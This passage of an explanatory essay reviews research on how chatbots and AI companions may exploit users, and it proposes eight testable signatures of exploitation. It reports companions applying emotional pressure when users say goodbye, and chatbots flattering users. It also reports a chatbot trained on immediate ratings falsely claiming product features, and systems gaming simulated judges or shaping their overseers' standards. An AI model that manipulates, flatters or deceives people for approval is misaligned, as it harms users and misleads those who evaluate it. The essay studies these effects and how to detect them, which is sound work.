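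Chai's experiments also offer a small test of stronger optimization. When the reward model chose among 16 replies instead of four, conversations grew by another 14%, with no sign of a peak. Training the reward model to predict the top rating of four stars barely changed conversation length, perhaps because users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether longer conversations or more frequent visits benefited users.

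### What companions say when people leave

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user, hold a short conversation and then say it was leaving, 200 times on each of six apps. Five of the apps responded with emotional pressure, in 37% of cases overall, ranging from 14% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, never did, so such replies are avoidable. The study doesn't show whether designers wrote this behaviour into the apps, training on engagement produced it, or the models learned it from fiction.

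The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, or a slightly different plain goodbye, and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
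|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| It has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| It demands an answer first | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| It asks if the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| It says it needs the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

All five kinds of pressure kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they enjoyed it. Many who wrote back did so only to be polite, to complain or to repeat that they were leaving. The promise of one more thing worked by raising curiosity, and in a repeat with 1,160 people it did so without raising enjoyment. That promise is an ordinary cliffhanger rather than a supernormal stimulus, but it meets the first two conditions for exploitation because it works whether or not the companion has anything worth saying.

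De Freitas suggests that a companion that acts hurt draws on people's urge to look after others, much as a cuckoo chick's calls draw on its hosts' urge to feed their young. The experiments so far give this idea little support. Guilt didn't explain why people stayed, and they stayed for the shortest time with the one of the five companions that said it needed them. People who have talked to the same companion for months might react differently.

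Users can discourage some of these tactics by leaving. Clingy or needy messages made people much more inclined to quit, so a company that tracked cancellations would have a reason to remove them. The same company would probably keep the promise of one more thing, which held people longest without making them more inclined to quit. But people rated even that message as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, so asking them directly would have revealed a problem that tracking cancellations missed.

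## How to tell a supernormal stimulus from real help

A product exploits people if a cue makes them respond more strongly, the stronger response doesn't correspond to a greater benefit, and they wouldn't endorse this if they knew about it. Outsiders can seldom observe all three conditions directly, but eight signatures are worth testing. A signature is an observable pattern that is more likely if a product exploits a motivational quirk than if it helps people.

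1. The response keeps rising past the range in which the cue tracked benefit.
2. Changing the cue while benefit stays fixed changes approval.
3. Use rises while enjoyment falls.
4. Approval drops after a delay, or once people know the outcome.
5. People seek limits on their own use.
6. The product's gains come from a vulnerable minority.
7. People do as well, or better, without the product.
8. As training pressure grows, approval rises while an independent measure of benefit falls.

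Every one of these also has innocent causes, just as most people with a cough don't have pneumonia.

### Changing the cue

Researchers test for signature 1 by varying the cue in steps and recording both approval and benefit at each step, as in the proposed experiment with graded praise. If a cue works only because it signals something useful, the response should level off once a stronger cue no longer signals more benefit, but if the cue works by itself, the response can keep rising. Shoppers may show the same pattern when they pick the reddest tomatoes, even past the point where a deeper red means a riper fruit. This does no harm if the redder tomatoes taste the same and cost no more.

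Testing for signature 2 requires two versions of something that differ only in the cue. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made such pairs from chatbot answers. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add one feature, such as flattery, jargon or padding, and then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten by the model. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. These people chose the flattering version about half the time, so flattery gained nothing on average. Language models acting as judges chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs. A company that uses a language model to judge answers in place of its users could therefore find this signature in the model's choices when it is absent from the users' choices.

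Approval can also respond strongly to a harmless cue. Compar:IA, a website of the French Ministry of Culture, shows visitors two anonymous chatbot answers and asks which is better. When a model had already answered the same question, the site randomly chose whether to show the stored answer all at once or a new one as the model wrote it. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) identified 265 texts that had appeared both ways. On average, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters even called it incorrect more often when it appeared all at once.

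Watching words appear one after another harms nobody. If such a trivial cue can halve an answer's success, signature 2 is probably common among harmless products and is weak evidence by itself. The researchers also detected no effect of slower answers on the votes, even though each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points.

Where nobody has run an experiment, researchers can adjust for style statistically. *MedArena* (2026), which compares chatbots by clinicians' choices between their answers, adds a term for style to the usual formula for such choices:

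chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(skill difference + w · style difference))

Style covers length, headings, lists, bold text and citations, each with its own weight w. A large weight suggests that the feature moves votes, but style often accompanies quality. For example, a heading helps a doctor find a dose faster. *Style over Substance* (2026) reports that when researchers trained a judge of emotion descriptions to disregard style, the judge's accuracy fell to near chance. The paper cautions that the adjustment may also have removed real signs of quality.

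### Following people over time

To test for signature 3, a company has to record how much the same people use and enjoy a product over weeks. If the product exploits them, use and enjoyment should diverge, because the drive to use something can outgrow the pleasure of it. Kirk and colleagues saw hints of this with friendlier chatbots. But the two can also diverge when a product helps, as when a student opens a flashcard app more often as an exam approaches, enjoys it less each day, and is later glad to have used it.

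People's feelings about a product also change because they get used to it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version drew on earlier conversations, another on a survey the person had filled in, and a third had no personal information. Repeated exposure changed how useful people found the chatbot and how close they felt to it much more than personalization did. Someone who had followed only the users of a personalized chatbot could easily have attributed the whole change to personalization.

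Signature 4 requires two ratings from the same person, one straight away and one when the consequences are known. If the advice exploited the rater, the second rating should be lower, because the cue works at once and the harm comes later. Bad luck can also lower the second rating. If the forecast gives a 5% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home is sensible advice, but someone who gets soaked will probably mark it down. Averaging over many people removes most of this problem.

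People's approval won't drop if they never discover the harm. Sharma and colleagues found Claude users who had acted on false beliefs, for instance by ending a relationship, and most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret.

People who use something against their better judgement have a reason to restrict it in advance (signature 5). A company can offer optional limits and measure how many people set them, how many keep them and how much people would pay for them. Most participants in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues set limits. But people also limit things they value, as when a reader sets an alarm to make herself put down a novel she doesn't regret buying. And someone who hasn't noticed a bad habit won't ask for help with it.

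### Who gains, and compared with what

To check for signature 6, a company can divide its users into groups before introducing a change, then measure how much of the gain comes from each group. Exploitation tends to produce concentrated gains because people differ in how strongly they respond to a cue. For example, people with gambling problems account for a large share of slot machine losses. But real help can also produce concentrated gains, as with screen readers, which are used almost entirely by people who are blind or have poor sight.

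Overall averages can hide this signature. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one Claude conversation in 300. Suppose a change to a chatbot raises approval from 50% to 80% in such conversations and leaves it at 80% in all others. Overall approval rises by only a tenth of a percentage point. The company would need about 2.5 million conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If it could pick out the vulnerable conversations and compare approval in those alone, it would need only about 11,000 conversations in total with each version.

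Signature 7 requires comparing users with a randomly assigned group who go without the product. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the product's effect with whatever led people to use it. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) reports that users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, had better sleep, relationships and life satisfaction after four weeks. But people often seek help when they feel worst, and many would have recovered somewhat anyway. A before-and-after comparison can't separate this recovery from the chatbot's effect.

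*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) shows how misleading it can be to judge advice by comparing people who followed it with people who didn't. In a randomized trial, 2,302 people in Britain talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal problem or their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. On a five-point scale of whether it had made them feel better, they scored about a point higher than those who hadn't followed it. But people who had followed a suggestion about their hobbies reported the same advantage, and the personal-problem and hobby groups didn't differ in well-being. Since everyone had talked to a chatbot, the trial doesn't show how people would have done without one.

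A product can also be worth having even if it has no lasting effect. Three weeks after a good concert, the audience may be no happier than people who stayed at home, but that doesn't make the concert a trick.

Whether a product appears to help can also depend on which outcome researchers measure. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, and others had no chatbot. People felt more understood by the agreeable chatbot than by the neutral one. They spent no less time with others, but they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

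In a separate experiment with 391 people, the agreeable chatbot gave more emotional support than the neutral one but no more useful information. When 500 others tried all three chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Feeling understood is itself a benefit, so these results describe a trade-off between two benefits, which people might or might not accept if they knew about it.

### Judging with hindsight

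Developers can look for signature 8 by saving versions of a chatbot during training and separately measuring how much people approve of each version and how well it serves them. If the search is exploiting errors in human judgement, the two measures should diverge. They can also diverge because the measure of how well the chatbot serves people is too narrow. For example, a chatbot learning to explain science to children may please them more and more while its score on a test of technical vocabulary falls.

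*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) produced this signature in a simulated shop and then tested a remedy. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has the details of three products, but the customer has to ask for them. Buying a product without the feature gives a benefit of −1, and buying nothing gives 0. Buying a product with the feature gives the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one gives 1.

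A large language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations to train a small chatbot. When the model judged them without knowing how the purchase had turned out, the chatbot learned to claim features that the products lacked. Its average rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit to customers was −0.71. At least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable, and on average customers would have been better off buying nothing. Approval and benefit therefore diverged in the stronger sense, though the customers were simulated and the chatbot won them over with false claims rather than an exaggerated cue.

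Liang and colleagues call their remedy reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. Before the customer judges the conversation, a simulation shows whether the purchase met the requirement. The same chatbot, trained this way, produced an average benefit of 0.18.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of a newer model, one for each kind of training. They rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product had the feature they needed. Buyers could return the product.

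| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating with hindsight (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 is a clear case of signature 4. The benefit of −0.16 suggests that people would have been better off buying nothing, but this is less certain because about 100 people used each chatbot and the margin of error is about 0.17.

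The method separates the outcome of a purchase from the sales talk. A customer's immediate judgement depends on their expectations, which the chatbot can inflate. If the simulator never sees the conversation, the chatbot's words can't affect how it evaluates a given purchase. For this reason, Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator can help. When they simulated the outcomes with the small chatbot's own model, the average benefit was still 0.12.

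### How a chatbot could game simulated hindsight

A chatbot can't change how the simulator evaluates a given decision, but it can influence which decision the person makes. If the simulator overestimates how well cafés do, training will favour advice to open one. This is hardly a problem for choosing a television, because a table of features shows whether each one has 8K resolution, but there is no such table for how a café's first year will go.

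Simulated people also make mistakes that a chatbot can exploit. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users may agree with a chatbot's errors, which lets it win approval in training without doing its task. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language models playing users with 451 real people. The simulated users were too cooperative, rarely showed realistic frustration, and gave more positive feedback than the real people did. Training can narrow this gap. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), specially trained simulators matched real people's ratings of 909 conversations better than models that were only instructed to act as users.

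*MONA* (2025) proposes nearly the opposite remedy. A system rewarded for later outcomes may learn a long series of steps that produces the reward in a way its overseers neither intended nor understand. MONA instead rewards each step according to an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, so the system gains nothing from such a plan. This relies on the overseer's foresight, which RLHS tries to avoid. MONA seems better suited to tasks where people can judge a single step but might miss a long scheme, and RLHS to tasks where one persuasive answer can mislead them.

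Waiting for real outcomes would avoid the simulator's errors, but it would give the product time to change the standards people judge it by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that some training objectives give a system an incentive to do this.

Judging after a short wait also misses later consequences. If each week's consequences count 90% as much as the previous week's, a judgement after N weeks leaves out 0.9ᴺ of the total weight, which is 66% after four weeks and 0.4% after a year.

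### An invented trial

Suppose a company randomly assigns 500 users to chatbot A and 500 to chatbot B. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Outcome | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of the answer immediately | 82% | 74% | A leads by 8 points (3 to 13) |
| Has solved the problem after four weeks | 51% | 58% | B leads by 7 points (1 to 13) |

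The trial assigned users to chatbots at random, so the groups should differ only by chatbot and by chance. If the chatbots were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 500 for approval and one time in 40 for solved problems. The trial is therefore good evidence that A gets more approval and fairly good evidence that B solves more problems. If a company with a million users chose A over B because of its approval rating, about 70,000 more people would be left with an unsolved problem.

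The trial doesn't show that A harms anyone. A still helps if 45% of similar people solve their problems with no chatbot, but leaves people worse off than having no chatbot if 55% do. The company would need a third group without a chatbot to find out.

These figures also don't show that A offers a supernormal stimulus. A might get more approval because it flatters users, but the reason might instead be that A gives them false information or that B puts them off with tedious questions. The company could test this by giving B's advice in A's tone and seeing whether approval rises. Some users may also prefer a pleasant conversation to a solution even after seeing the figures, which the company could check by showing them the figures and asking.

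Missing answers could account for B's lead of 35 people. Suppose the company couldn't reach 50 of A's users and counted all of them as having unsolved problems. If 35 of them had solved their problems, the two chatbots would be tied. The trial is also rather small. With 500 users per chatbot, it would miss a real difference of seven points about 40% of the time, so finding no difference would have been weak evidence that there was none. With about 790 per chatbot, it would miss a difference of that size 20% of the time.

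### What a company can check

Some signatures show up in records that companies already keep, and others require an experiment.

| Signature | What a company's own logs can show | What needs a randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Response outruns benefit | Approval at the strengths of the cue already in use | Effect of each strength on approval and benefit |
| 2. Cue alone moves approval | A link between cue and approval, after adjustment for quality | Effect of the cue by itself |
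| 3. Use up, enjoyment down | The pattern, if the company also surveys users regularly | Whether a particular feature causes it |
| 4. Approval drops later | The drop, if the company asks again | Whether another version would hold up better |
| 5. People seek limits | Limits set, apps deleted and reinstalled | Effect of the limits on use and well-being |
| 6. Gains from a minority | How concentrated use and spending are | Which group supplies the gain from a change |
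| 7. People do as well without it | Almost nothing | The whole comparison |
| 8. Training separates approval from benefit | Approval of each saved version | Benefit from each version |

Logs rarely record what happens in the rest of a person's life. Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so even their large study would have missed a user who expressed regret in a new conversation a week later.

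Large online companies already compare new versions on randomly chosen users, so many of these trials would require little more than asking those users about outcomes later. Signature 7 is harder to test because some users have to give up the product. Outside researchers can pay people to stop using a product, as they have done with Facebook, but they can't test a feature or a stage of training that only the company can change.

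### Combining the evidence

The strength of a signature as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how often exploitative products show it divided by how often helpful ones do. If 60% of exploitative products and 20% of helpful ones show a signature, the ratio is 3. With two independent signatures,

new odds = prior odds × first ratio × second ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a product exploits people. The prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. They then learn that many users set limits on their own use, which has a likelihood ratio of 3, and that people in a randomized trial did as well without the product, which has a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds become 0.43 × 3 × 2 = 2.57, and the probability is 2.57/3.57, or 72%.

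This calculation is correct only if the two signatures are independent among exploitative products and also among helpful ones. Falling enjoyment and a low delayed rating would not be independent, because fading novelty can cause both. Suppose rising use with falling enjoyment has a ratio of 3, and that among products that show it, 60% of exploitative ones and 50% of helpful ones also get lower ratings after a delay. The delayed rating then adds a ratio of only 1.2, and the probability rises to 61% instead of 72%. If the two signatures always occurred together, the probability would stay at the 56% that the first gives by itself.

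A missing signature is also evidence. If 60% of exploitative products and 20% of helpful ones show a signature, then 40% and 80% lack it. Its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which lowers the probability that a product is exploitative from 30% to 18%.

All these ratios are illustrations. To measure real ones, researchers would need a large set of products whose effects were already known from other evidence, and no such set exists. Rough guesses can still show which evidence would change someone's mind most.

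Testing for eight signatures also makes false alarms likely. If each appears independently in 20% of helpful products, 83% of them will show at least one and about half will show at least two. Critics could make a case against almost any product, and companies could defend it, by reporting only the results that suit them. Both should decide what counts as a signature before they look, and then publish every result.
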